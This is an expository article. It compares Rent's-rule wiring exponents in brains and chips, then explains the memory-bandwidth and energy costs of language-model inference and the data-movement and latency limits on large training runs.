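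Most of the excess arises because modellers who lack data on which neurons connect will connect them at random, which raises the exponent. Partzsch and Schüffny do not expect this to cause problems in networks of up to about 10,000 neurons, the largest at the time, but warn that it could in networks a few orders of magnitude larger.

The real worm's exponent of 0.83 is also too high to keep wiring low as a network grows. At that rate, a block 100 times as large would have 45 times as many external connections. Partzsch and Schüffny suggest that in such a small nervous system, space limits the wiring less than function does. They ask whether larger brains make room for complex wiring by spacing their neurons further apart.

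They also built an artificial network to show when a single exponent fails to describe the wiring. It had 100 groups of five neurons, and every neuron in a group connected to every other (p = 1). The groups formed a grid, and in one version each group connected only to its neighbours (p = 1/2). No single power law described the whole network. Brains may well have different wiring rules at different scales too, since they combine dense local circuits with sparser long fibres. We can therefore infer little about the links between neurons from an exponent for links between human brain regions.

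### Measurements on single neurons

The best neuron-level evidence comes from the fruit fly. Scheffer and colleagues (2020), in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, mapped about 25,000 neurons and compared the brain's anatomical regions with computer circuits. They measured a region's computation by counting its presynaptic sites, where neurons release transmitter, and its external connections by counting the neurons with synapses both inside and outside the region. Almost all the regions fell in the range typical of circuits that engineers have packed as tightly as possible, which have Rent exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7.

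That range is wide. With the same k, a region with 100,000 presynaptic sites would have ten times as many connections at p = 0.7 as at p = 0.5. Scheffer and colleagues also did not fit an exponent to the fly's regions.

An exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 corresponds to a D between 2 and 3.3, which is lower than Bassett and colleagues' values. The difference could come from how the two studies count connections. Scheffer and colleagues count a neuron once, however many partners it has outside the region. Engineers count pins the same way, because one pin carries one signal regardless of how many gates receive it. Bassett and colleagues count every link separately, even in the chip. The two studies therefore cannot confirm or refute each other.

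*Percolation may explain efficiency, robustness, and economy of the brain* (Tian and Sun, 2022) reports a physical Rent exponent of about 0.90 for 23,008 individual fly neurons. This exponent comes from a simulation based on the fly's wiring and does not measure the wiring itself. Tian and Sun simulated the neurons' activity, then kept each anatomical link with a probability that depended on how often the two neurons fired together. They chose at random which synapses excite and which inhibit, because the microscope images do not show this.

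There seems to be no published Rent exponent from the neuron-level maps of flies, mice or humans that appeared between 2023 and 2026. *The fractal brain*, a 2022 review, lists the mammalian neocortex as an open case. *Unveiling universal aspects of the cellular anatomy of the brain* (Ansell and Kovács, 2023) looked for power laws in the shapes and sizes of cells in human, mouse and fly tissue, but not in their connections.

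The data for such a measurement exist. Besides the complete fly brain, Cirunay (2026) describes networks of 55,571 neurons from a male fly's optic lobe and 18,945 from a mouse's visual cortex. A new measurement could well differ from the old ones. *Geometric Scaling Law in Real Neuronal Networks* (2024) found that the probability of a connection between two fly neurons falls as a power of the distance between them, while in networks of brain regions it falls exponentially.

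### Similar exponents with different causes

Rent's rule holds in many systems that do not compute anything, so the power law alone is not a sign of information processing. *Network architecture of energy landscapes in mesoscopic quantum systems* (2018) lists the London Underground among the examples, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found the same kind of scaling in the blood vessels of rodent brains and in fungi. *Evolution of semantic networks in biomedical texts* (2018) calculates Rent exponents for networks of words, which have no wires. The size of the exponent is more informative, because the topological exponents of the blood vessels and fungi were about 0.1 to 0.35, far below those of brains and chips.

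Networks that fit the same range can still have very different structures. Scheffer and colleagues found that three quarters of neuron pairs in their fly map are connected through fewer than three intermediate neurons, even when only connections with at least five synapses count. In a test chip with roughly as many units, a signal typically passes through 60 others. A neuron connects to hundreds of other neurons, whereas a gate connects to only a few other gates.

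The proposed causes differ as well. Scheffer and colleagues think both brains and chips follow the rule because tight packing saves time, energy and material. Bassett and colleagues think both balance wiring cost against the benefits of complex connections. Donath derived the rule from engineers' habit of dividing a machine into units and subunits, a habit with no obvious counterpart in evolution. An intermediate exponent is compatible with all three explanations.

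Betzel and Bassett (2017), in *Generative Models for Network Neuroscience*, point out that very different mechanisms can build the same network. Bassett, who also led the 2010 study, and Betzel call describing brains by summary statistics "fact collecting" and say it gives little insight into how the networks grow or work. They recommend instead writing down an explicit wiring rule, using it to generate artificial networks, and checking whether these match real brains in ways the researchers did not build in.

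Betzel and Bassett describe a study that compared 13 wiring rules on brain scans of 380 people. The best rules combined a preference for short connections with a preference for linking similar regions. They also cite work in which rules based on similar connections reproduced known scaling laws of physical networks. If rules of this kind also produce realistic Rent exponents, the exponents would not be evidence that evolution selected for logical capacity.

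## What moving data costs when a language model runs

A chip sends a bit by changing the voltage on a wire. Raising the voltage from zero to V draws an energy of

E = C × V²

from the power supply. C is the wire's capacitance, the charge it needs per volt. Half of the energy turns into heat as the wire charges, and the other half when it discharges. Capacitance is proportional to length, and an ordinary wire on a chip has about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre. At 0.7 volts, charging one millimetre therefore takes about 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule, or fJ, is 10^−15 joules).

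The wire draws this energy only when its voltage rises. In a stream of random bits, that happens once every four bits on average, so the wire uses about 25 fJ per bit per millimetre. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* gives about 600 fJ for moving a bit across a whole chip, or 24 fJ per millimetre if the chip is 25 millimetres wide. Wires in memory chips use more, partly because they run at about 1.1 volts. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a text-generating accelerator, assumes 200 fJ per bit per millimetre for these wires.

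Moving data uses energy only when signals change, so the power used depends on the data itself. For *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested 36 memory chips. The chips used 29% more power when every signal on one set of internal wires kept changing than when none did.

Shrinking transistors has cut the energy used by arithmetic more than the energy used by wires. The capacitance of a millimetre of wire depends mainly on the proportions of its cross-section and spacing, which change little as chips shrink. Between the 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre generations, the energy per unit length of wire fell less than twofold, while the energy per multiplication fell 2.1- to 3.2-fold. These figures come from *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (kevins981, 2021), a blogger's notes on a paper by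 Google's chip designers.

### The energy of arithmetic, memory and links

The best-known comparison of arithmetic with data movement comes from a 2014 talk by the engineer Mark Horowitz on 45-nanometre chips. In his figures, which Vivienne Sze reproduces in a set of slides, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules (1 pJ is 1,000 fJ). Reading a 32-bit number from a small memory on the chip takes 5 pJ, and reading one from a separate memory chip takes 640 pJ.

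Accelerators now use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory chips in the same package as the accelerator. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses published energies for each part of the A100, Nvidia's main AI accelerator from 2020, to predict the energy of complete training and inference runs. Its predictions had average errors of 3 to 7%, without any fitting to those runs.

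The table gives both sets of figures, with data movement per byte. In the last column, the H100 figures are from tests of the chip's components, reported in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026). The on-chip figure comes from *LLMET* (2026), a model of future memories. The link figures, used in *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026), are industry targets for neighbouring chips in one package.

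| Step | 45-nanometre chips | A100 | Newer figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation | 3.7 pJ (32-bit) | 0.70 pJ (16-bit) | 0.52 pJ (H100, 16-bit) |
| Reading a byte from on-chip memory | 1.25 pJ (8 kilobytes) | 13 pJ (inside a core), 38 pJ (40 megabytes, shared by all cores) | 7 pJ (128 megabytes, modelled) |
| Reading a byte from off-chip memory | 160 pJ | 105 pJ | 93 pJ (H100) |
| Sending a byte to another chip | not listed | 64 pJ | 5 to 10 pJ (same package) |

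On the A100, reading a two-byte weight from HBM takes as much energy as 300 arithmetic operations in the chip's matrix units. The ratio is this high partly because those units use so little energy per operation. The same operation in the A100's general-purpose circuits takes 13 pJ, about 18 times as much. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) explains how Google's TPUs achieve a similar saving. In an ordinary processor, most of the energy of a small operation goes to control circuits and to fetching the operands. A TPU passes the numbers through a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, each wired directly to its neighbours, so it uses each fetched number more than 100 times.

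Reading a bit from a larger on-chip memory takes more energy because the wires are longer. *LLMET* estimates 0.5 to 0.9 pJ per bit for a memory of 40 to 128 megabytes, and 2.4 to 2.8 pJ for one of a gigabyte. In tests of the real chip, the A100's 40-megabyte memory takes 4.7 pJ per bit, nearly ten times the modelled value. The measured figure probably includes the energy used to move the data across the chip to the core that needs it.

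Estimates for HBM differ for a similar reason, as the highest include the accelerator's own wiring. Olgun and colleagues measured up to 248 watts in the memory of Nvidia's H200 while it delivered 4.52 terabytes per second, or 6.9 pJ per bit. *RPU* cites 3.44 pJ for the same generation of memory, and the figures above for the H100 and A100 correspond to 11.7 and 13.1 pJ. Of the A100's 13.1 pJ, the memory uses 4.6 and moving the bit through the accelerator uses the other 8.5.

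Even within the memory, most of the energy goes to moving data. In the *RPU* model, opening a row of memory cells takes only 0.18 pJ per bit, and the rest goes to wires within each layer, vertical connections between layers and the interface to the accelerator. The next generation, HBM4, may not lower the total much, since Olgun and colleagues project that it will use 6.2 to 6.7 pJ per bit at its standard voltages.

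The energy needed to move data between chips also depends on distance. Nishi, Poulton and colleagues (2023) built a link that could carry one bit 1.2 millimetres using 0.19 pJ, about a fortieth of the 8 pJ needed to move a bit between separate A100s.

### Arithmetic intensity and the balance point

An expensive read matters less if the chip does a lot of work with the data. Engineers measure this by arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs per byte it moves from memory:

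I = operations / bytes

A chip with peak arithmetic speed P and memory bandwidth B can then run the program at no more than

speed = min(P, B × I)

The two limits are equal when I = P / B, the chip's balance point. Memory limits the speed when I is below this value, and arithmetic limits it when I is above.

We can calculate balance points from the specifications in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026). The H100's peak on 16-bit numbers is about 990 trillion operations per second, or 1,979 trillion if half the weights are zero and the chip skips them. With the lower peak and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, its balance point is 295 operations per byte. One version of the H200 has slightly slower arithmetic and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, so its balance point is lower, at 174.

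Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *AI and Memory Wall* that the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware tripled every two years over two decades. Memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold every two years, and the bandwidth of links between chips grew 1.4-fold. Over the 20 years, arithmetic became 60,000 times faster, memory 100 times and links 30 times, so the balance point between arithmetic and memory rose about 600-fold.

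That number overstates the problem, because some of the growth in arithmetic came from using shorter numbers. The same bandwidth delivers twice as many 16-bit numbers as 32-bit ones. Xiaoyu Ma and David Patterson of Google compare Nvidia's GPUs at a fixed 64-bit precision in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. From 2012 to 2022, arithmetic became 80 times faster and bandwidth grew 17-fold, so the balance point rose 4.7-fold. At the rates Gholami and colleagues found, it would have risen 23-fold in ten years.

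The gap has grown more slowly in recent accelerators too. Patel and Singh estimate that arithmetic speed grew about sevenfold and bandwidth fourfold from the A100 to Nvidia's B200, which followed about four years later. That raises the balance point about 1.8-fold, half the factor the 20-year trend would predict.

Manufacturers have kept bandwidth growing partly by adding memory stacks. In the specifications that Ma and Patterson list, GPUs went from four stacks of HBM2, introduced in 2016, to eight stacks of HBM4 in 2026. The maximum bandwidth per GPU rose from 1.2 to 16.4 terabytes per second, or about 1.7-fold every two years. But the price of HBM per unit of bandwidth rose 35% between 2023 and 2025.

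Geometry makes it hard for memory bandwidth to catch up with arithmetic. Arithmetic circuits fill the area of a chip, while HBM has to connect along its edge. A chip twice as wide has room for four times as many multipliers but only twice as many memory connections. Packing more multipliers into the same area adds no edge. Blocks of logic gates with a high Rent exponent have the same problem, because the number of connections they need grows faster than their perimeter.

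### Producing one token

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To produce the next token, the accelerator goes through these steps:

1. It converts the latest token into a list of activations.
2. It reads the weights of the first layer from memory and performs two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition.
3. In a part of the layer called attention, it compares the latest token with all the earlier ones. To do this, it reads a stored record of each earlier token, and it adds a record of the latest token for later use.
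4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every layer, picks the next token from the result, and starts again.

The accelerator must read all these weights again for each new token, because its on-chip memory can hold only a tiny fraction of them. The accelerator also cannot simply process several future tokens together, since each depends on the one before it.

Suppose that a model uses 100 billion weights for each token and stores each in one byte. The accelerator has a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second and can perform 5 × 10^15 operations per second, roughly like a GPU of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. (The weights a model uses for a given token are called its active weights, and some models have many more in total.) Ignoring the stored records for now, the time per token is:

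- reading the weights: 10^11 bytes / (8 × 10^12 bytes per second) = 12.5 milliseconds
- arithmetic: 2 × 10^11 operations / (5 × 10^15 operations per second) = 0.04 milliseconds

A single user therefore gets at most 80 tokens per second, and the arithmetic circuits do useful work only 0.3% of the time. Doubling the bandwidth would raise that limit to 160 tokens per second, while making the circuits twice as fast would have almost no effect.

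Gholami and colleagues observed the effect by comparing two older language models of nearly the same size. BERT-Base processes all the tokens of a text together, while GPT-2 generates them one by one. Both need about the same number of operations for texts of equal length, but GPT-2 moves far more data and took significantly longer. The test ran on an ordinary Intel processor with one text at a time, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not the size of the effect on a modern accelerator with many users.

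### Sharing each read among many users

Operators avoid most of this waste by batching, or generating tokens for many users at once. The accelerator reads each weight once and applies it to every user's activations. In the example, 312 users would need 12.5 milliseconds of arithmetic per step, as long as it takes to read the weights. Each additional user adds almost no time until the batch reaches that size, after which arithmetic becomes the limit and everyone's text slows down.

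This calculation leaves out the stored records of earlier tokens, which engineers call the key-value cache. Every user has a different conversation, so the accelerator has to read each cache separately. Its size in bytes is

C = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each record has a key and a value. "Heads" means the number of key-value pairs that each layer stores per token. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, each with 8 heads of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, this comes to 328 kilobytes per token. Patel and Singh calculate 1.3 gigabytes for a context of 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for 128,000.

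With n users, W bytes of weights and N active weights, the time for one step is approximately

t = max( (W + n × C) / B, 2 × N × n / P )

The first term is the time spent reading memory, and the second is the time spent on arithmetic, excluding the attention step. The table applies the formula to the example, first with negligible caches and then with a cache like Llama 3's for a context of 4,096 tokens.

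| Users | No cache: tokens per second each | No cache: total | 4,096 tokens: tokens per second each | 4,096 tokens: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 79 |
| 30 | 80 | 2,400 | 57 | 1,700 |
| 300 | 80 | 24,000 | 16 | 4,800 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 25,000 | 5.5 | 5,500 |

With the longer context, arithmetic never becomes the limit, however large the batch, because each additional user adds 0.17 milliseconds of reading but only 0.04 milliseconds of arithmetic. In this example, the two added times are equal at a context of about 1,000 tokens, so the figure of about 300 users applies only to very short conversations.

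Memory capacity may run out even earlier. The caches of 300 users would take up 400 gigabytes, nearly three times the memory of an H200. Spreading them over several accelerators solves the capacity problem but adds arithmetic and bandwidth in the same proportion, so reading from memory remains the bottleneck.

This result also holds for the attention step. In Llama 3, eight parts of the attention calculation share each stored key and value, so the accelerator performs about 8 operations per byte of cache. That is far below the balance point, which is in the hundreds. Older designs such as GPT-3 did not share keys and values. Patel and Singh calculate that GPT-3's cache would take 618 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, more than its weights. They see the newer forms of attention as a response to limited bandwidth.

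Batching saves energy as well as time. With the H100's figures, reading the example's 100 gigabytes of weights takes 9.3 joules, and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.1 joules. When 90 users share the read, each user's share also falls to 0.1 joules per token. Reading the 4,096-token cache adds another 0.13 joules per token, which batching doesn't reduce because each user has a separate cache.

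The arithmetic circuits sometimes do unnecessary work when they could be idle. Matrix units process blocks of a fixed size, so if a batch is too small to fill a block, the chip fills the rest with zeros. When Karfakis and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an A100 with batches of 1 to 32, the chip performed up to 64 times as many operations as the model needed. The extra operations did not slow the chip down, because it was waiting for memory anyway, but the padding accounted for up to 20.5% of the energy that went to computing and moving data.

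### Experts and shorter numbers

Many large models use mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many groups of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Mixtral, for example, has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion per token, so an accelerator serving a single user has to read less than a third of the model for each token.

Much of this advantage disappears in a large batch. Different tokens select different experts, so the accelerator reads nearly all of them, but each expert serves only some of the users. If the 100 billion active weights in our example belonged to a model with a trillion weights, the average expert would serve a tenth of the batch, and balancing arithmetic and weight reading would take about 3,100 users instead of 312. Memory therefore limits the speed of a mixture-of-experts model over a wider range of batch sizes, even though the model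 does less arithmetic than a conventional model of the same total size.

Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the time needed to read the weights, so a single user can get 160 tokens per second. The number of users at which arithmetic takes as long as reading depends on how the accelerator multiplies. If it converts the weights back to 8 bits first, arithmetic takes as long as before, and the number falls to 156. If it multiplies 4-bit numbers directly at twice the speed, the number stays at 312.

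Weights are easier to store in fewer bits than activations are. According to Patel and Singh, the GPTQ method can reduce a 175-billion-parameter model to 3 or 4 bits per weight with minimal loss of accuracy. But in models above roughly 6.7 billion parameters, a few activations are often about 100 times larger than the rest. A simple 8-bit scale that includes these outliers has too few steps left to represent the ordinary values accurately. Using fewer bits for the numbers in the cache also helps, and in long conversations it can save more time than using fewer bits for the weights.

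### When arithmetic is the limit

Unlike when it writes a reply, a model reading a prompt has all the tokens from the start, so the accelerator can process them together, reading each weight from memory once and using it for every token. In our example, a 1,000-token prompt needs 40 milliseconds of arithmetic but only 12.5 milliseconds to read the weights. Arithmetic is therefore the limit for any prompt longer than about 312 tokens, even with a single user. Gholami and colleagues also exempt long inputs and large batches from their argument.

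A user's waiting time can be a misleading guide to the operator's costs. Suppose 100 users each send a prompt of 10,000 tokens and get a reply of 500 tokens, with the same model and Llama 3's cache size. Each prompt takes 0.4 seconds of arithmetic. If the accelerator generates all the replies together, each step takes about 54 milliseconds, mostly for reading caches, and the replies take 27 seconds. Divided among 100 users, that is only 0.27 seconds of accelerator time per reply. Users therefore wait mostly for memory reads, even though the accelerator spends more of its time on arithmetic for the prompts.

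Ma and Patterson note that operators often run the two phases on different servers, which lets them choose different hardware for each. They add that diffusion models, which generate a whole text or image at once and then refine it repeatedly, mainly need more arithmetic. They criticize how current accelerators handle the writing phase, which matters more for reasoning models because they write long chains of intermediate text before answering.

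Even for writing, faster arithmetic can save more energy than more bandwidth. Karfakis and colleagues used their energy model to simulate 144 A100-type GPUs running DeepSeek-V3, a large mixture-of-experts model, with contexts of 16,000 tokens and a required speed of at least 15 tokens per second for every user. Doubling either arithmetic speed or bandwidth saved no more than 6% of the energy per token if the batch sizes and the division of the model among the GPUs stayed the same. When their program could change both, doubling arithmetic speed saved 31% and doubling bandwidth saved 26%.

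They explain that the speed requirement had kept the batches small. Faster arithmetic made larger batches possible, so more users shared each read. The result might not hold for newer hardware, since the A100 has less arithmetic relative to its bandwidth than the B200. DeepSeek-V3 also stores keys and values in a compressed form that all parts of its attention share, which reduces the reading per user. Still, the simulation shows that removing one bottleneck can relieve another.

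The part of a system that limits speed may not be the part that uses the most energy. Karfakis and colleagues measured some A100 runs that took nearly the same time, within 10%, but differed up to 6.6-fold in energy per GPU. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026), which models a new way of stacking memory, attributes at most 6% of the power to memory when the system mainly reads prompts and 33% when it writes responses. The share for writing is probably too low, because the model assumes that the arithmetic chip always draws its full 792 watts. In the model, faster memory lowered the energy per token by 13%, mostly because the arithmetic chip ran for less time. The saving from shorter running time plausibly applies to real systems too.

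With such fast memory, the bottleneck becomes the host, the ordinary computer that directs the accelerator. The same model allows 4 milliseconds per step for the host, and the memory is idle during that time, which is 71% of each step.

Dividing a model among several accelerators can also shift the limit away from memory bandwidth. With eight accelerators, each reads an eighth of the weights, which would cut the 12.5 milliseconds in our example to 1.6. But if they split every layer, they have to combine their results twice per layer, or 160 times per token in a model with 80 layers. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, the exchanges add another 1.6 milliseconds, and text for a single user is generated only about four times faster, not eight.

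The messages in these exchanges are small when the batch is small, so links with more bandwidth would save little time. Ma and Patterson therefore argue that chip networks used to generate text should be designed for low latency ahead of high bandwidth. They suggest layouts with fewer stops between chips, and switches that add up partial results passing through them.

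## Communication limits on training across many chips

In 2017, training the first transformer, the design behind today's language models, took 12 hours on 8 GPUs. Meta used around 16,000 GPUs for about two months to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. The GPUs in such a run have to exchange results continually, and the more GPUs there are, the more these exchanges delay the computation.

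A training run consists of many steps. In each step, the model reads a batch of text, often several million tokens, and predicts every token from the ones before it. It then works backwards through its layers to compute a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to improve the predictions. Finally, it adjusts all the weights slightly. A step takes about 6 operations per weight per token, 2 for the prediction and 4 for the gradient. The next step uses the adjusted weights, so it can't start until this one finishes.

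### Four ways to split the work

In data parallelism, each group of accelerators has a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of text. The groups have to add up their gradients before the weights can change.

Tensor parallelism divides the weights within each layer, so the accelerators have to combine their partial sums before the calculation can go on.

With pipeline parallelism, each accelerator holds a few consecutive layers and passes its activations to the next accelerator. Expert parallelism, which works only for mixture-of-experts models, puts a layer's experts on different accelerators and sends each token's activations to the expert that processes them.

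Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, argue that there are no other basic methods of dividing training across chips. A single matrix multiplication can be divided only along the batch or along the two sides of the weight matrix. Any further division must put different matrices on different accelerators, either one after another (layers) or side by side (experts). Attention can also be divided along the length of a text, which they treat as a form of data parallelism.

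The table applies their formulas to a model with 100 billion weights in 100 layers, a batch of 4 million tokens and 10,000 activations per token. The calculation assumes 4,096 accelerators holding 64 copies of the model, with each copy divided into 8 pipeline stages and each layer into 8 parts. The developers of Falcon-180B used the same division. For the last row, 8 groups of experts replace the 8 parts per layer.

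| Method | What accelerators exchange | How often | Data each one receives per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | 6 GB |
| Tensor | Partial sums | After every one or two matrix multiplications | 55 GB |
| Pipeline | Activations | Whenever a token moves to the next stage | 0.3 GB |
| Expert | Activations | At every layer | 3 GB |

An H100 needs at least 0.6 seconds for its share of the arithmetic. InfiniBand, the network between servers, delivers about 50 gigabytes per second to each GPU, so transferring the 55 gigabytes of partial sums would take 1.1 seconds. NVLink, which connects the eight GPUs inside a server, is about nine times faster and would take 0.12 seconds. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within a group of tightly linked chips and use the slower network for the other methods.

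Pipeline parallelism sends the least data but can leave accelerators idle. If the whole batch went through the pipeline at once, only one stage would be working at any time. Developers therefore cut the batch into m microbatches that follow each other through the s stages. The idle share of the time is then

(s − 1) / (s − 1 + m)

With 8 pipeline stages and 32 microbatches, accelerators are idle 18% of the time. A newer schedule removes this idle time by postponing the part of the gradient calculation that no other stage needs. It still needs about twice as many microbatches as stages, and with smaller microbatches, each accelerator reads its weights from memory more often.

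### Less arithmetic for each byte

Suppose we train the same model with data parallelism alone, ignoring that it is too big for one H100. Each step takes 2.4 × 10^18 operations. To add up the gradients, every accelerator receives about two numbers per weight, or 400 gigabytes, however many accelerators there are. Each accelerator therefore performs 60,000 operations per byte it receives if there are 100 accelerators, and 600 if there are 10,000.

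To stay busy, an H100 on InfiniBand has to perform about 20,000 operations for each byte it receives. In the run with 10,000 accelerators, each step takes 0.24 seconds for arithmetic and 8 seconds for exchanging data.

Combining the methods makes the decline slower. We can picture a matrix multiplication as a block whose three sides are the batch and the two dimensions of the weight matrix. If we cut it into cubes of width d, each accelerator performs d³ multiplications but exchanges data only through the faces of its cube, in proportion to d². With eight times as many accelerators, each cube is half as wide, so each accelerator has an eighth of the arithmetic and a quarter of the traffic. The operations per byte fall by half instead of eightfold. (The same ratio of surface to volume gives a three-dimensional grid its Rent exponent of 2/3.)

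Training a larger model takes more arithmetic per step, but each accelerator's share still shrinks as accelerators are added. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the best use of a given amount of computing is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. Four times as much computing is therefore enough for twice as many weights and twice as many tokens. If the batch size and the length of the run stay the same, there are twice as many steps, and each must do twice as much arithmetic in half the time. The run needs four times as many accelerators, and each performs half as many operations per step.

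### The bandwidth limit

Ege Erdil, of the research institute Epoch AI, and David Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a training run can get before communication between chips makes it inefficient. They assume a three-month run, 20 tokens per weight, a batch of 4 million tokens and a model with 100 layers, each containing two weight matrices. Their simplified model leaves out the attention calculation, hardware failures and uneven use of experts, so real runs should do worse.

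To keep an accelerator busy, its share of the work must meet two conditions. Its piece of a weight matrix must be wide enough that the arithmetic takes at least as long as exchanging the partial sums. The minimum width is

d = (4/3) × C / B_link

where C is the number of multiply-and-add operations per second and B_link is the number of values per second that the links deliver. It also has to process enough tokens at a time that the arithmetic takes at least as long as moving gradients to and from memory:

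n = C / B_mem

where B_mem is the memory bandwidth in one direction, also in values per second.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a server with eight H100s as one large accelerator, because its links to other servers are the tightest bottleneck. For such a server, d is about 26,400 and n is 591. Keeping 100 pipeline stages busy takes 200 microbatches of 20,000 tokens, so the batch is large enough for 34 copies of the model. The largest efficient run divides each layer into about 90 pieces and so uses 34 × 100 × 90, or about 300,000, servers. Those 2.4 million H100s could perform about 2 × 10^28 operations in three months, enough to train a model with roughly 13 trillion weights.

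In general, the largest efficient run is

T = (1/480) × (b × C × t / (L × d² × n))²

where b is the number of tokens per batch, t is the length of the run in seconds and L is the number of layers. Because d and n depend on C, the limit rises with the fourth power of link bandwidth and falls with the fourth power of arithmetic speed. Links twice as fast would raise it 16-fold, until latency became the tighter limit. Arithmetic twice as fast, with the same links and memory, would lower it 16-fold. This is why the H100 has a slightly lower limit than the older A100, which reaches 3 × 10^28. Such high powers also magnify any error in the inputs, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the result accurate only to within an order of magnitude or two.

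Larger runs are possible but wasteful. Past the limit, the speed of each accelerator falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of accelerators. With the cube root, eight times as many accelerators would each work half as fast, so the cluster would be only four times as fast.

The two researchers also built a detailed simulation that searches for the best way to divide each run. It puts the limit where accelerators fall below 80% of the speed a single one can sustain. The table shows how the limit changes with better hardware.

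| Hardware | Conventional model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers on InfiniBand | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
| Latency ten times lower | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |

Either improvement alone raises the limit for conventional models by at most 20-fold, but both together raise it 2,500-fold. Once the links are fast enough, latency becomes the bottleneck.

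### The latency wall

Extra accelerators can make up for slow links, at a price, but they cannot shorten a chain of operations that have to follow one another. A model with N weights trains on 20N tokens, so it needs 20N/b steps. Within a step, the calculation goes through two matrix multiplications per layer on the way forward and two on the way back. If each takes at least τ seconds, including the message that follows it, a step takes at least 4 × L × τ. All the steps have to fit into the run:

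(20N / b) × 4 × L × τ ≤ t

The largest possible model therefore has

N = b × t / (80 × L × τ)

weights. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that even a tiny matrix multiplication takes an A100 about 4.5 microseconds, mostly to start and finish the operation. Messages between GPUs also take microseconds, so they set τ to 9 microseconds. With 120 layers, Epoch AI calculates a maximum of about 400 trillion weights. The run would have about 1.8 billion steps of 4.3 milliseconds each and take around 2 × 10^31 operations. No number of accelerators could complete a larger one in three months.

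Latency is negligible in current runs. The model with 100 billion weights needs 500,000 steps, so in a three-month run each step could take 15 seconds, about 4,000 times the minimum set by latency. But since 2017, latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant hardware property.

It may not be possible to reduce the latency of messages between chips much further. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut is about the most that anything like present technology allows, because a message would then take only several times as long as a single memory access. Distance also sets a limit, since light in glass fibre travels about 200 metres per microsecond and millions of accelerators take up a lot of space.

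### Larger batches, shallower models and longer runs

Both limits grow with the square of b/L. Accelerators can process the tokens in a batch in parallel, but layers and steps must run in sequence. Doubling the batch halves the number of steps, and halving the number of layers halves the shortest possible step time. Either change allows a model with twice as many weights, which takes four times as much computing to train. A model with fewer layers needs wider ones to keep the same number of weights, and wider layers are also easier to divide among chips.

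The trouble with larger batches is that they eventually stop helping. A batch gives only an estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights, and once the estimate is accurate, more text hardly improves it. In a widely used approximation, the progress made in one step is proportional to

1 / (1 + b₀/b)

where b₀ is called the critical batch size. A batch of size b₀ achieves half the maximum progress per step, and one twice as large achieves two thirds. Doubling the batch at that point therefore doubles the arithmetic in each step for only a third more progress.

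The critical batch size grows as the model improves, because smaller errors are harder to detect in a small sample. The efficient limit depends heavily on how fast the batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows as the cube root of the number of weights. The number of layers grows almost as fast in the models they looked at, so b/L hardly changes. With the faster growth that DeepSeek's researchers reported, the efficient limit rises from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 operations. A third estimate of the growth rate, from 2024, gives a limit of 3 × 10^30 and would give the 13-trillion-weight model a batch of roughly 100 million tokens.

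There is even less evidence about depth. Developers have made larger models deeper, but the researchers found no good study of how much performance a shallower model of the same size would lose.

The latency wall also depends on the number of tokens per weight. Many developers train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla law recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. For the same amount of arithmetic, such a run has more steps and a smaller model to divide among the chips. At 60 tokens per weight instead of 20, training reaches the latency wall at a third of the computation.

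Both limits grow with the square of the training run's length. Extending a run from three months to nine lets the same accelerators perform three times as many operations, but raises the limits ninefold. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading models has grown about 1.4-fold per year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who started later could use better chips and algorithms. If the trend continues, training times would reach nine months around 2027, after which further growth would have to come from more or faster chips.

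### How close the largest runs have come

In November 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected training to reach the first limit in about three years, based on round numbers of a hundredfold gap and 4.2-fold growth per year. Epoch AI's own summary gives more precise figures, with the largest known run at 5 × 10^25 operations and the limit at 2 × 10^28, a 400-fold gap. At four- to fivefold growth per year, closing that gap would take longer, 3.7 to 4.3 years, so training would reach the limit between mid-2028 and early 2029.

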